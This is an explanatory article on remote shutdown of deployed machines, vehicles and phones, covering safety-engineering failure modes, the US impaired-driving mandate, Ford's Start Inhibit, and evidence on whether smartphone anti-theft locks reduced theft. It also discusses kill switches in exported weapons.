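# Remote shutdown of deployed systems: safeguard or single point of failure

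## What remote shutdown is and the safety terms needed to judge it

Remote shutdown means stopping a deployed system, or keeping it from starting, through a command or condition that someone controls from a distance. Many makers of cars, buses, solar inverters and drones can do this to products they have already sold, and the provider of an AI service can do it to a customer's account. The vendor, which makes or supplies the system, usually has this control, rather than the operator, which owns or runs it. One exception is the anti-theft lock that California has required on smartphones since 2015, which the owner can trigger remotely.

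People often use "kill switch" to mean remote shutdown, but the phrase also covers local devices that raise different problems, such as the red button on a lathe or the cord that cuts a speedboat's engine when the driver falls overboard.

### One press, two switches

Suppose a stamping press in a factory has an emergency-stop button beside it and stays connected to a server that its vendor runs in another country. Pressing the button or sending a stop command from the server cuts the power to the same motor.

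EU law requires an emergency stop button on most machinery, with exceptions for hand-held tools and for machines where a button would not reduce the risk. The regulation that replaces the current directive on January 20, 2027 keeps that requirement. Engineers design the button so that a panicking worker, or a bystander who has never run the machine, can use it. It stops the machine as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine. Normally, current flows through a closed switch in the button while the machine runs, and pushing the button opens the switch and breaks the circuit. A severed wire also breaks the circuit, so the machine stops instead of continuing to run with a button that no longer works.

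Remote shutdown changes who can stop a machine. Anyone standing at the machine can press its emergency stop button, but an outsider has to get into the factory first. A remote shutdown server accepts commands from anyone with the right credentials, who could be a thief on another continent. A worker whose sleeve is caught in the machine doesn't have those credentials and can't use the remote shutdown.

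It also changes what that person can see. The worker sees the hand under the ram (the part that comes down), while a technician at the vendor sees motor currents, fault codes and the time of the last contact. The technician's view can be better, because the technician may know that forty presses of the same model have developed the same crack in the brake, a pattern no single factory could discover. But the technician cannot tell whether somebody is leaning into the machine at that moment, or what else in the factory depends on it.

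The button stops one press. The server can also stop a single press, and it may be able to stop many at once. Per-unit disabling is remote shutdown aimed at one identified machine, chip or account, as when the vendor blocks a stolen press by its serial number. Fleet-wide disabling reaches all units of a model, region or vendor at once, as when the vendor halts every press with the cracked brake.

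The local stop button acts at once, while a remote command from the server has to cross a network and may arrive late or never. Nobody should rely on remote shutdown to protect a worker from immediate injury. Machinery standards treat even the local button as a complementary measure, a backup to the guards and interlocks that protect people without anyone having to notice the danger. Remote shutdown suits slower problems, such as a newly discovered defect, a theft, or a customer who is misusing the product.

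### How a stop function fails

Five terms from safety engineering are enough to describe what can go wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the press |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A condition in which the system poses an acceptably low risk to people and surroundings | The motor is off, a block holds the ram, and no one is underneath |
| Missed stop | The system keeps running when it should have stopped; engineers call this failure on demand | The vendor orders a stop, the factory's internet link is down, and the press keeps stamping |
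| False stop | The system stops when it should have kept running, through a fault, an error or an attack; engineers call a false stop that comes from a fault a spurious trip | A clerk types the wrong serial number and halts a healthy press |
| Single point of failure | One part whose failure or misuse is enough to bring down the whole system | One administrator's password unlocks the stop command for every press the vendor has sold |
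| Common-cause failure | One event makes several supposedly independent parts fail together | The factory keeps a spare press, but both machines install the same faulty update |

A remote stop function lets somebody halt a dangerous press, but a safety engineer also counts it among the parts that can break. It depends on an employee's judgment, a server, a cryptographic key that shows the order is genuine, a network, a receiver in the press and a relay that cuts the motor. A fault in any of these can cause a missed stop, and a fault in most of them can also cause a false one.

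Guarding against one error also tends to make the other more likely. If the press keeps running when it loses its connection to the server, anyone can defeat the remote stop by unplugging a cable. If it halts instead, every internet outage stops production. Engineers call the second design a dead-man's switch, but "expiring permission" describes it better here because the unit stops unless the vendor renews its permission to run in time. Which design is better depends on how often each error would occur and how much harm each would do.

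The harm a remote shutdown can cause depends on whether stopping puts the system in a safe state, which it mostly does for an industrial press but may not for a car in the fast lane.

The failures described so far are accidental, such as a relay wearing out. An engineer can measure how often relays fail across many presses and years, then calculate that two independent relays, each failing once in a thousand demands, will fail together about once in a million. Security also has to account for deliberate attacks, where this calculation no longer holds. An intruder who has stolen the vendor's credentials can wait for months, then stop both the main machine and its spare in the week when a stoppage would do the most harm. The same intruder could instead cause a missed stop by blocking the vendor's order when it is needed. Ten years without a false stop is therefore good evidence about the relays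 but hardly any evidence about what an intruder might do.

### A hard case: impaired-driving technology in US cars

The definition is useful only if it handles borderline cases well. The best-known one is a US requirement for vehicle technology that opponents call a kill switch. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in November 2021, directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles.

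NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reproduces the wording. The technology may monitor the driver's performance to identify impairment, detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or do both. If the result is positive, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without direct action from the people in the car. That rules out the ignition interlock, which some convicted drunk drivers have to blow into before the engine will start.

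The technology's undisputed purpose is to prevent drunk-driving deaths. In 2023, NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per deciliter or higher, about 30 percent of all US traffic deaths. *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), cites an insurance-industry estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Preventing that many deaths, about four-fifths of the 2023 total, would require nearly every car on the road to have the system and the system to rarely miss a drunk driver.

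Kelley Blue Book's *Explaining the Car ‘Kill Switch’ Controversy* concedes that the law arguably creates a kill switch, since a car could deactivate itself, but not one that anybody outside the vehicle could control. Some of the law's opponents describe it as remote shutdown. Congressman Russ Fulcher, a sponsor of a bill to repeal the requirement, said it "would allow a third party to shut off your vehicle" (Corr, 2026). A campaign advertisement in Michigan warned that it would let "the government and AI" take control of cars, but Michigan Public's *Fact check* (2026) found the claim of government remote control inaccurate.

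That is the right place to draw the line, because the car's own sensors make the measurement, its own computer compares it with a threshold, and no one elsewhere decides when the system acts. If the car's antenna were removed, the impaired-driving system would work as before, but a vendor could not disable the car over the mobile network if it were stolen. The law's definition of the technology neither requires nor forbids an outside connection. MADD, a campaign group, says it rejects any system that gives the government or the police access, but the definition contains no such restriction.

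Software updates make this line less clear. According to MADD, carmakers could add impairment detection to the driver-monitoring cameras already in many cars for as little as a few dollars per vehicle, using an over-the-air update (new software sent by radio or internet). A vendor that can send the detection software can later send a stricter version, or one that classifies every driver as drunk. Someone at a distance would then control the condition, and the system would meet the definition of remote shutdown. Kelley Blue Book reports that some privacy advocates fear this. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns the update channel more than the law. A vendor whose updates reach the software that lets a car start could keep the car from starting even if Congress had never legislated on drunk driving.

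A geofence is a rule that enables or disables a system according to its measured location. By the same reasoning, it counts as remote shutdown whenever the vendor can redraw the boundary, because the vendor then decides where the system may run, even though the system measures its own location.

The impaired-driving system is not remote shutdown, but it can fail in the same two ways, by locking out a sober driver (a false stop) or letting a drunk one drive (a missed stop). The risk of these errors is largely why no rule exists yet. NHTSA estimates that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of them a year, given 227 billion driving trips. That estimate looks low, since one error per thousand trips would come to 227 million. The agency knows of no technology that claims to come close to that accuracy.

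MADD can point to two suppliers to support its claim that the technology already exists. Seeing Machines announced alcohol detection in its driver-monitoring system in September 2025, and Smart Eye has said its version will be built into two Japanese models in 2028. In two 2024 reviews, NHTSA found nothing on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Both claims can be true, because a sensor good enough to sell, or to trigger a warning, may still be far too unreliable to decide whether a car will start.

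Testing is another obstacle, because a federal safety standard needs a test that gives manufacturers a definite pass or fail. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car yet has a built-in breath or touch sensor to test with it.

NHTSA also has to decide what the car should do after a positive result. It considers preventing or limiting motion likely to be effective if the car has not yet moved. This resembles a start inhibit, which blocks a stopped machine from restarting but does not affect a moving one. Once the car is moving, stopping it in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

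The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comment in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct responses, but its February 2026 report gives no date for a rule. In January 2026 the House voted down an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie that would have cut off funding for the work; according to Michigan Public, 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in voting against it. But in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). NHTSA has announced that it will seek approval to gather data for a study of a "telltale", an indicator that would warn the driver. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, reported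 on October 24 that the agency had neither issued regulations nor formally proposed them, so carmakers do not have to install anything yet.

### Three positions

People hold three views of a vendor's ability to stop machines remotely. Supporters consider it a safeguard because a vendor that learns of a defect, a theft or a dangerous use can stop the machine before it hurts anyone, wherever it is. Critics consider it a single point of failure because whoever controls, steals or mishandles the command can stop thousands of machines that people depend on. Others would accept remote shutdown only with limits built into the machine or the command system, such as a cap on how many machines one command can stop.

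## How vendors disable one unit or a whole fleet

Suppose thieves steal a stamping press from a factory, and its owner asks the vendor to disable it. The most obvious way is to send that press a command not to run. The vendor could also let its permission to run expire, block it from running outside a set area, suspend an account, or send new software. All five methods can disable the press, but they behave very differently when the connection fails.

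### From request to release

A direct command starts with a request, which might come from the owner, the police, a lender or the vendor's own safety staff. The vendor should record who wants which machine stopped, and why. Without that record, nobody can later tell a justified stop from an employee's prank, or notice that the reason for the stop no longer applies.

The vendor then has to check that the person asking is who they claim to be, and that this person is allowed to stop this particular press. If it skips the first check, a competitor can phone and pose as the owner. The second check is easier to get wrong, because the right to stop a machine changes when the machine changes hands. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that Mathew Marulla, who leased an electric Ford Focus in 2013 and returned it in 2016, could still use his old login years later to see where the car was and start it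 remotely. A remote command to disable the car would presumably have worked for him too.

Next, the vendor looks up the machine. The owner has the serial number from its metal plate, but the vendor has to send the message to a modem, so it uses a database to link the two. A mistyped serial number can send the message to the wrong machine. Even a valid request will reach the wrong machine if a mechanic has moved the modem from one press to another and nobody has updated the record.

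The lookup also determines how many machines stop. If an employee enters a model or a region instead of a serial number, or a script repeats the order for every serial number in the database, the same process disables a whole fleet instead of one unit. The later steps are the same as for one press.

The vendor's server now writes a short message containing the press's identity, the command, a counter that rises with each new command, and an expiry time. It adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. Without signatures, anyone who can send the press a message can stop it. Some systems use one shared secret both to sign and to check, which takes less computing power but puts the secret inside the press. If every press holds the same secret, a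 thief who extracts it from one can send valid commands to all of them.

A signature protects nothing unless the press checks it. The receiver should act on an order only if:

- the signature matches the message;
- the message names this press, or a group that includes it;
- the counter is higher than in the last order it accepted;
- the order has not lapsed.

If the receiver doesn't check the name in an order, an attacker can forward a genuine order for one press to any other. If it doesn't check the counter, an attacker can replay a recorded stop order after the vendor has released the machine. If orders never expire, one that arrives a month late because the press had no signal could stop the press weeks after the police returned it to its owner.

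When a press receives a shutdown order, its controller may need to finish the current cycle before stopping, because cutting the power mid-stroke could leave the ram hanging over somebody's hands. The controller also has to save the order in memory that survives a power cut, or thieves can clear it by unplugging the press and plugging it in again.

After receiving a shutdown command, the press should send back a confirmation, preferably based on a measurement such as zero current in the motor, because receiving the command doesn't prove that the relay opened. Without confirmation, the vendor can't tell a disabled press from one that is still running in a cellar without reception.

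The last step is lifting the block. If the vendor can't do this, a machine stopped by mistake never runs again, and a stolen press stays useless even after it is recovered. Releasing a machine requires as strict a check of authority as stopping it, since a thief who talks the call center into lifting the block can use the machine again. Release should also work offline, because the police may find the press in a cellar with no signal.

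### Expiring permissions and account locks

The vendor can disable the press by letting the signed permission in its controller expire. Suppose each permission lasts seven days and the press fetches a new one every day. The factory can then lose its internet connection for up to six days without losing production, but thieves who take the press just after a renewal can use it for a week. In general, if a permission lasts *L* and the press renews it every *r*, the press keeps running through any outage shorter than *L* − *r* and can run for up to *L* after the vendor decides to stop it. A longer permission therefore causes fewer false stops but can delay intended ones for longer.

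A licence that lapses unless the vendor renews it will stop a stolen press even if the thief removes the antenna, which is why some proposals for AI chips rely on such licences. The method needs a clock that the user can't set back. If the vendor's renewal server stays down, every press the vendor has sold will halt within a week, even though nobody ordered a shutdown. Porsche owners in Russia reported a related failure in 2025, when cars would not start after their tracking system apparently lost contact.

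An account or activation lock makes the machine depend on a record that the vendor keeps. With a smartphone's anti-theft lock, a thief can wipe a stolen phone, but during setup the phone contacts the maker's server, which still links it to the owner's account, and setup stops. A machine that checks only at setup can run offline indefinitely afterwards. By contrast, every request to an AI service passes through the provider's servers, so suspending the account takes effect at the next request, and the service also stops working if the connection is lost.

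The lock applies to an account, which may cover more than one machine. A manufacturer with forty presses under one account could lose the use of all forty in a dispute over a single invoice. The vendor's records can also be wrong. Microsoft released Windows Vista with a function that severely limited any copy it identified as pirated, then removed the function after customers complained that it had done the same to genuine copies.

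### Geofences

A geofence has to work with a measured position, which is never exact. Let *d* be the distance from the measured position to the boundary, positive inside the permitted area and negative outside it. Let *e* be the position error, so that the machine is almost certainly within *e* of where the receiver puts it. A strict geofence lets the machine run only if

*d* ≥ *e*, and the time is within the permitted hours.

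A lenient geofence requires only *d* > −*e*, so it stops the machine only when the machine is almost certainly outside. For an excavator on a building site with a position error of 10 meters, the strict and lenient rules disagree in a strip 20 meters wide along the boundary. The strict rule disables the excavator if the receiver puts it 6 meters inside the fence, although it is probably still on the site, while the lenient rule lets it run if the receiver puts it 6 meters outside, although it has probably left. Within the strip, the designer has to risk either disabling a machine that is inside the fence or letting one run outside it.

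Limits on when a car can be driven can be as restrictive as limits on where. Ford once applied for a patent on a system for repossessing cars. According to the Rossmann Group wiki's *Ford repossession patent*, the system could draw a geofence around the owner's home and allow limited driving inside it, only on certain days or at certain times.

A receiver in a tunnel or an underground garage may get no position fix, so the designer has to decide what the machine will do without one. If it keeps running, covering the antenna with aluminum foil defeats the geofence, but if it stops, parking underground disables a machine that never left the permitted area. A compromise is to rely on the last good fix for a limited time, perhaps ten minutes, and then stop. This works like an expiring permission, except that it is renewed by each new satellite fix instead of by the vendor.

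A satellite position fix can also be wrong. The receiver times signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Radio waves travel about 30 meters in a ten-millionth of a second, so a signal that bounces off a building and arrives that late makes its satellite seem about 30 meters farther away. Between tall buildings, several signals may be late at once.

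Attackers can deliberately create timing errors that make a satellite receiver miscalculate its position. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so their signals are very faint on the ground, and the format of the civilian GPS signal is public. A small transmitter nearby can drown out the real signals or replace them with imitations that give a false position, which is called spoofing. Europe's Galileo satellites send data that a receiver can authenticate, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. A thief could use spoofing to make a stolen excavator appear to be still on its site. An attacker could also make every machine within range of the transmitter appear to be outside its geofence at the same moment, a common-cause failure.

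Once a geofence boundary is stored in the machine's memory, the machine can enforce it without contacting the vendor. The vendor needs a connection only to change the boundary, and disputes over geofences are mostly about who has the right to change it.

### Over-the-air updates

A software update can disable cars and other machines, even those without a shutdown feature. The machine checks the new software's signature, which shows who sent it but not what it does, and then installs it. The new version may prevent the motor from starting or limit its power, either by design or because of a bug. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi sent owners of its roughly 1,500-horsepower SU7 Ultra an update that capped output at about 900 horsepower, then withdrew it after complaints.

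How much an update can do depends on which of the machine's computers it can reach. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a disagreement about this between the Norwegian bus company Ruter and the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. Ruter tested one of Yutong's electric buses in 2025 and concluded that the manufacturer had access to the battery and power supply and could disable the bus remotely. Yutong called the findings "technically impossible", saying that the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that operators approve every update.

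A British investigation that ended in January 2026 agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible, though there was no evidence that anyone had sabotaged a bus this way. Two inquiries contradict the manufacturer's denial, so Ruter's reading is more likely. The operator's approval would be a safeguard only if the operator could tell what an update does before accepting it. Ruter was confident that it could delay signals to the bus and gain insight into the updates. Singapore's public buses avoid the problem more crudely by requiring authorized staff to update the software on site through a cable, which means visiting every bus.

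### What happens when the connection fails

When a unit loses its connection, it tends to miss a shutdown sent as a direct command or an update, so it keeps running. A unit that depends on expiring permissions, or on an account that a server checks at every use, tends to stop working even though the vendor did not intend to shut it down.

| Route | Does it need a live connection? | What happens when the connection is lost? | Can it single out one unit? | Can the operator override it? |
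|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Yes, when the order goes out | The unit keeps running if the order has not arrived, and stays blocked if it has | Yes, by the unit's identity | Only with a release code or the vendor's help |
| Expiring permission | From time to time, for renewals | The unit runs until the permission expires, then stops | Yes, if each unit has its own permission | Not without tampering with the clock or the software |
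| Geofence | Only to change the boundary | The stored boundary still applies; losing the satellite signal is a separate failure, and the design determines the result | Yes, if each unit has its own boundary | Usually only by moving the unit back inside |
| Account or activation lock | At setup, at login or at every use, depending on the design | A unit that checks only at setup keeps running; one that checks at every use stops | Only if the unit has its own account or record | No, the vendor has to restore access |
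| Over-the-air update | Only for the download | The unit keeps its current software | Yes, if the vendor can address units individually | Sometimes, by refusing the update; rarely after installation |

An operator who refuses all updates also goes without the repairs they contain, including fixes for security holes.

### Ford's Start Inhibit

Ford sells a direct command, Start Inhibit, by subscription. It keeps a vehicle from starting even with an authorized key nearby, which helps against thieves who clone keys with devices they buy online. The feature comes with the Ford Security Package, which is free for the first year. After that, the package costs $7.99 a month in the United States or CA$9.99 in Canada, according to Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall* (July 2026). *Ford Offers Kill Switch On Almost All New Models* (Reynolds, 2026) lists fewer eligible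 vehicles than its title suggests: select F-150 and Super Duty pickups from 2024 on, and the 2026 Expedition, Bronco Sport and Mustang Mach-E.

Anyone the owner has authorized in Ford's phone app can move a slider to trigger Start Inhibit, which blocks the vehicle from starting. The vehicle needs an active plan, a working data connection and sufficiently recent software. If it is running when the order arrives, it keeps running until the driver switches it off, and then it will not start again, according to Ford's support page.

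The app also generates a single-use six-digit code, which an owner with no phone or no reception can type into the vehicle's center screen to lift the block. An owner who has lost both the phone and the code can call Ford, whose agents confirm the caller's identity before helping. If someone needs emergency medical attention while the vehicle is blocked, Ford advises calling 911.

The police have no direct control over Start Inhibit. The owner first files a police report and then calls Ford's call center, where an agent verifies the report with the police and starts tracking the vehicle. Ford told Carscoops in December 2025 that its call center will activate Start Inhibit if the police request it, but that the feature "isn't linked directly to authorities". By Ford's description, Start Inhibit can't stop a vehicle while it is being driven, although Police1, a news site for police officers,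 describes the call center and the police using it "to shut down the engine". Nothing suggests that the vehicle checks for a police report, so this safeguard depends on Ford's staff following the procedure.

Start Inhibit also depends on the connection. An owner who turns off data sharing with Ford also turns off the feature. To stop thieves from doing the same, Ford lets only authorized users override the connectivity settings, and its call center disables the factory reset once it has verified a theft. Those measures protect only the on-screen menus, so a thief who jams the signal or removes the modem before the command arrives can probably still drive away.

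Ford has had to undo such blocks in bulk. Its commercial-vehicle business, Ford Pro, offers fleet customers a separate version that can block vehicles on a schedule, such as overnight. In an undated notice, Ford Pro told customers that it had found a bug in the schedules and had disabled the commands for blocking and releasing vehicles. It said it would release every vehicle that was blocked or due to be. Every fleet that relied on the overnight block lost that protection. Leaving the blocks in place after disabling the commands would have been worse, because customers would have had vehicles that wouldn't start and no command to release them.

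### The late-payment claim

In July 2026, a Ford Bronco owner posted a video from the side of an expressway, saying that Ford had shut off the engine in 60-mile-an-hour traffic because a payment was late. The video drew millions of views. Wright notes that nothing from Ford backs up the story (*Ford owner says his new car was remotely shut down*, 2026).

Start Inhibit doesn't fit the owner's account either, because it cannot stop a running engine and that month's list of eligible vehicles included the Bronco Sport, a different model, but not the Bronco. An update could in principle do what the owner described, but nobody has produced evidence of one, and new cars sometimes break down. In August 2025, a rapper similarly claimed that Tesla had deactivated his Cybertruck. Tesla said that his video and a letter he attributed to the company were both fake, according to Renesis's *Tesla responds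 to rapper's viral video claiming his Cybertruck was deactivated* (2025).

Accounts of Ford's response differ. Wright reported on July 30 that Ford had not publicly said whether any remote shutdown had occurred. The same day, the Texas radio station WBAP published *Viral Ford Bronco Shutdown Claim Raises Questions About Remote Vehicle Controls* (2026), which calls the claim unsupported and refers to a denial by Ford.

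In February 2023 the US Patent Office published Ford's application for a vehicle repossession system. If an owner didn't acknowledge a notice of an overdue payment, the system could disable cruise control and automated windows, according to Fortune (2023), and a self-driving car could drive itself to a place convenient for the tow truck. Ford first said, in a statement that Snopes quoted, "We don't have any plans to deploy this." By August, a spokesperson had said, "We are no longer pursuing this patent application or this idea," according to Auto Dealer Today's *Ford Not Pursuing Remote Vehicle-Control Patent* (2023).

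Those statements describe Ford's intentions, which could change. Ford's call center can already arrange a start block on an enrolled vehicle after a theft, and little besides company policy and the law would prevent it from blocking the car of an owner who had missed a payment. Such a block would keep a parked car from starting but would not stop a moving one.

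## The case that remote shutdown is a safeguard

Supporters of remote shutdown worry more about the machines than about the vendor, which the Bronco story presented as the threat. Among thousands sold, thieves will steal some, buyers will misuse others, and a few will have defects that the factory missed. Police officers and technicians can't get to all of these machines before they do harm, but a remote command can, and a stopped machine usually does less damage than a running one. Remote shutdown also discourages theft, because fewer thieves will steal a machine they know won't work.

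Deterrence is the boldest of these claims, because the benefit would come even when nobody sends a command. There is also more evidence on it than on the others, because Apple added an anti-theft lock to the iPhone in September 2013, other makers followed, and police in several cities count stolen phones.

### Why supporters wanted a lock on every phone

Schneier (2013), in *Preventing Cell Phone Theft through Benefit Denial*, compares phone locks to the ink tags that shops attach to clothes. Both spoil the stolen goods rather than catch the thief. He expected a lock to deter crime provided that thieves could not revive the phones for resale and attackers could not use the system to disable other people's phones.

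In California, the case for a lock rested on the weakness of the alternatives. State Senator Mark Leno, who wrote the bill, argued that the police were overwhelmed and that an American database of stolen phones was useless once a phone had left the country (California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection, *Bill Analysis*, 2014). Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, found similar gaps in the international blacklist. A 2012 industry report listed only eight countries where every network used it, and thieves could get around it by giving a blocked phone the identity number of a legitimate one.

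A thief can't tell from the outside whether a phone has a lock, so what matters is the average takings. If a share *q* of phones is locked, a working phone sells for *W* and a locked one for *B*, a thief can expect

(1 − *q*) × *W* + *q* × *B*

per phone. Suppose a working phone brings $300 and a locked one $60 for parts. With a fifth of phones locked, the average is $252, which hardly changes the thief's calculation. With nine-tenths locked, it is $84. The committee's analysis compared this to herd immunity, which can require vaccinating 80 to 95 percent of a population. Nobody had measured the corresponding threshold for phones, and even a lock on every phone would leave the thief with *B*.

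Minnesota passed the first state law in 2014. *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) requires any new smartphone made on or after July 1, 2015 to come with an anti-theft function or be able to download one, for free. A buyer who never downloads it has no lock, so the law does little to raise *q*.

The California Legislature went further in *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), which covers phones made from the same date and sold new in the state. The lock must come with the phone, survive a factory reset and block calls (except emergency calls), texts, browsing and apps for an unauthorized user. The owner must be able to reverse the lock, and only the owner or someone the owner picks may turn the feature off. A shop that knowingly sells a phone without it risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

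The California bill requires a phone to prompt its owner during setup to enable the lock. If the owner declines, the phone still complies with the law. This requirement is narrower than "on by default", which is how people often describe the lock and how the committee's analysis described it.

### Did the lock cause the fall in thefts?

In early 2015, officials in San Francisco, New York and London announced large falls in smartphone theft. The local news site SFBay reported San Francisco's counts for iPhones and for all smartphones. Subtracting the first from the second gives the counts for other makes.

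| Robberies in San Francisco | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

New York reported 25 percent fewer iPhone robberies over the same two years, according to MacSurfer's *Kill switches 'cut thefts' in London, New York and San Francisco*. London reported 40 percent fewer smartphone thefts in the year after October 2013 than in the year before.

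The state mandates can't have caused these falls directly, since they applied only to phones made from July 2015. Any effect came from the lock that Apple had already introduced. The threat of legislation may have prompted the other companies to act sooner. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, relays a reader's observation that Google and Microsoft promised their own locks only after Minnesota had acted.

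Robberies of other phones in San Francisco provide a rough comparison, because few of those phones had a comparable lock in 2014. If iPhone robberies had followed the same trend, there would have been about 1,526, so the actual number was 39 percent lower. But some thieves probably switched targets. After Apple introduced its lock, San Francisco robberies of Apple products fell by 38 percent, while those of Samsung products rose by 12 percent. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that criminals had learned to pick devices without a kill switch, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). This is good evidence that thieves noticed the lock, but it also means that some of the robberies shifted to other victims, so the comparison overstates the lock's benefit.

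CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22 percent in the same period. iPhone robberies were about 23 percent lower than they would have been if they had followed that trend. Extra policing may be one reason for the general decline. According to the committee's own analysis, the city's transit agency had used a $1 million federal grant to put more police on its vehicles, and reported 77 percent fewer smartphone thefts there.

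The effect was smaller in other cities. According to police data collected by the *Wall Street Journal* and summarized in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, iPhone thefts fell 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin, but rose 32 percent in Seattle. The cities that announced their results in February 2015 were home to the lock's leading advocates, so their figures may be unusually favorable. A handful of cities picked by a newspaper isn't a fair sample either.

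A comparison between states with and without a mandate would have helped, but makers said most phones sold in the country would meet California's standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015). Besides requiring a kill switch, Minnesota's law barred shops from paying cash for used phones and made them keep records of the sellers, as Security Magazine's *Minnesota Enacts Nation's First Law Requiring Smartphone Kill Switch* reports.

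By 2017 smartphone thefts in San Francisco had fallen by half from 2013, and District Attorney George Gascón credited the California law, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. By then almost no phones without the lock remained for comparison. The lock probably reduced iPhone theft in its first year, since thefts fell most steeply for the phones that had it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and it clearly varied by place.

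### How thieves adapted

Farrell warned in 2015 that a lock the owner can reverse might have the same weakness as the blacklist, because thieves might learn to reverse it too. Some did, by watching victims type their passcodes before stealing the phones, then using the codes to turn off the tracking. Apple responded in 2023 with a setting that also requires a face or fingerprint, and made it the default in iOS 26.4, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026). Other thieves reset locked iPhones with illicit software, a gap that Apple has reportedly closed, according to TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference*.

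The trade in stolen phones remained profitable in London, which recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, a decade after the lock's first successes. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes one network that smuggled up to 40,000 stolen devices to China in 2024 and 2025. Thieves wrap phones in foil to block their signals, and middlemen in London unlock them or break them up for parts. As the locks improve, criminals increasingly pose as a trusted organization or threaten owners to get their passwords.

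The count fell to 71,867 in 2025. It was 39,793 from January to August 2026, down 19 percent from the same months of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). But the total for August 2026 was 3,963, higher than the 3,311 of August 2022.

Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, made the deterrence argument when he announced Apple's latest security changes: "If stolen phones cannot be reactivated, their value collapses." His force says a "significant number" of the stolen phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated, but doesn't give the number. The force was also running its largest operations ever against phone thieves. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* (2026) reports that the police credit a dedicated task force for the decline in phone theft.

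Where offences fell supports that explanation. London had about 6,700 fewer offences from January to May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, a drop of 20.6 percent. Westminster, where the police had concentrated their effort, accounted for about 4,500 of that drop. In the rest of London the drop works out at roughly 10 percent. Apple's change was worldwide and should have affected every borough, so policing probably explains most of the difference between Westminster and the rest of London, though some Westminster thieves may have moved elsewhere in the city.

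### The industry's objection

CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, opposed the idea at first. In a June 2013 filing to the Federal Communications Commission, it argued that every network operator would have to know the format of the disabling message, so the format could not stay secret. Hackers could then disable customers' phones in bulk, including those of soldiers and police officers, and the owners could not call for help, according to Computerworld.

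Ten months later the association, CTIA, announced its *Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* (2014), in which Apple, Google, Samsung and the largest US carriers promised a free anti-theft tool on new phones from July 2015. CTIA's president still warned against creating a "trap door" for hackers. But the commitment allowed a tool that buyers had to download, and in May 2014 CTIA signed a letter opposing California's bill, which required the lock to come preinstalled.

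The design had also changed. In its filing, CTIA had objected to a permanent kill that anyone with the right message could trigger. The tools companies promised in 2014 were reversible and left emergency calls working, and Apple's required the owner's account and password. An attacker would have to break into a million accounts, or into Apple, to lock a million iPhones that way. CTIA's objection was sound for the design it described, and it still applies to any fleet in which one shared secret can shut down every device.

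### Switches in exported weapons

When the insurgent group ISIS took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it captured three army divisions' worth of US-supplied equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It used some of these weapons to seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States ended up bombing equipment it had supplied. *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an invited essay published in Scientific American that year, argues that weapons such as tanks should have a kill switch, as iPhones do.

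The essay proposes giving each weapon a permission that expires unless a coded satellite signal renews it. The signal would arrive routinely unless the weapon had been stolen. The switch could be held by the army that bought the weapons or by the government that supplied them. If the supplying government held it, the weapons would become a service that it could end. The essay also considers giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council, but says vetoes would usually prevent its use.

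The strongest objection is that an enemy who learns the shutdown code can disable the owner's weapons. Armies already worry more about a tank that won't start than about one that gets stolen, so crews can start tanks without a key. The essay acknowledges this risk but argues that digital signatures are well tested and that the United States already secures its nuclear weapons with codes.

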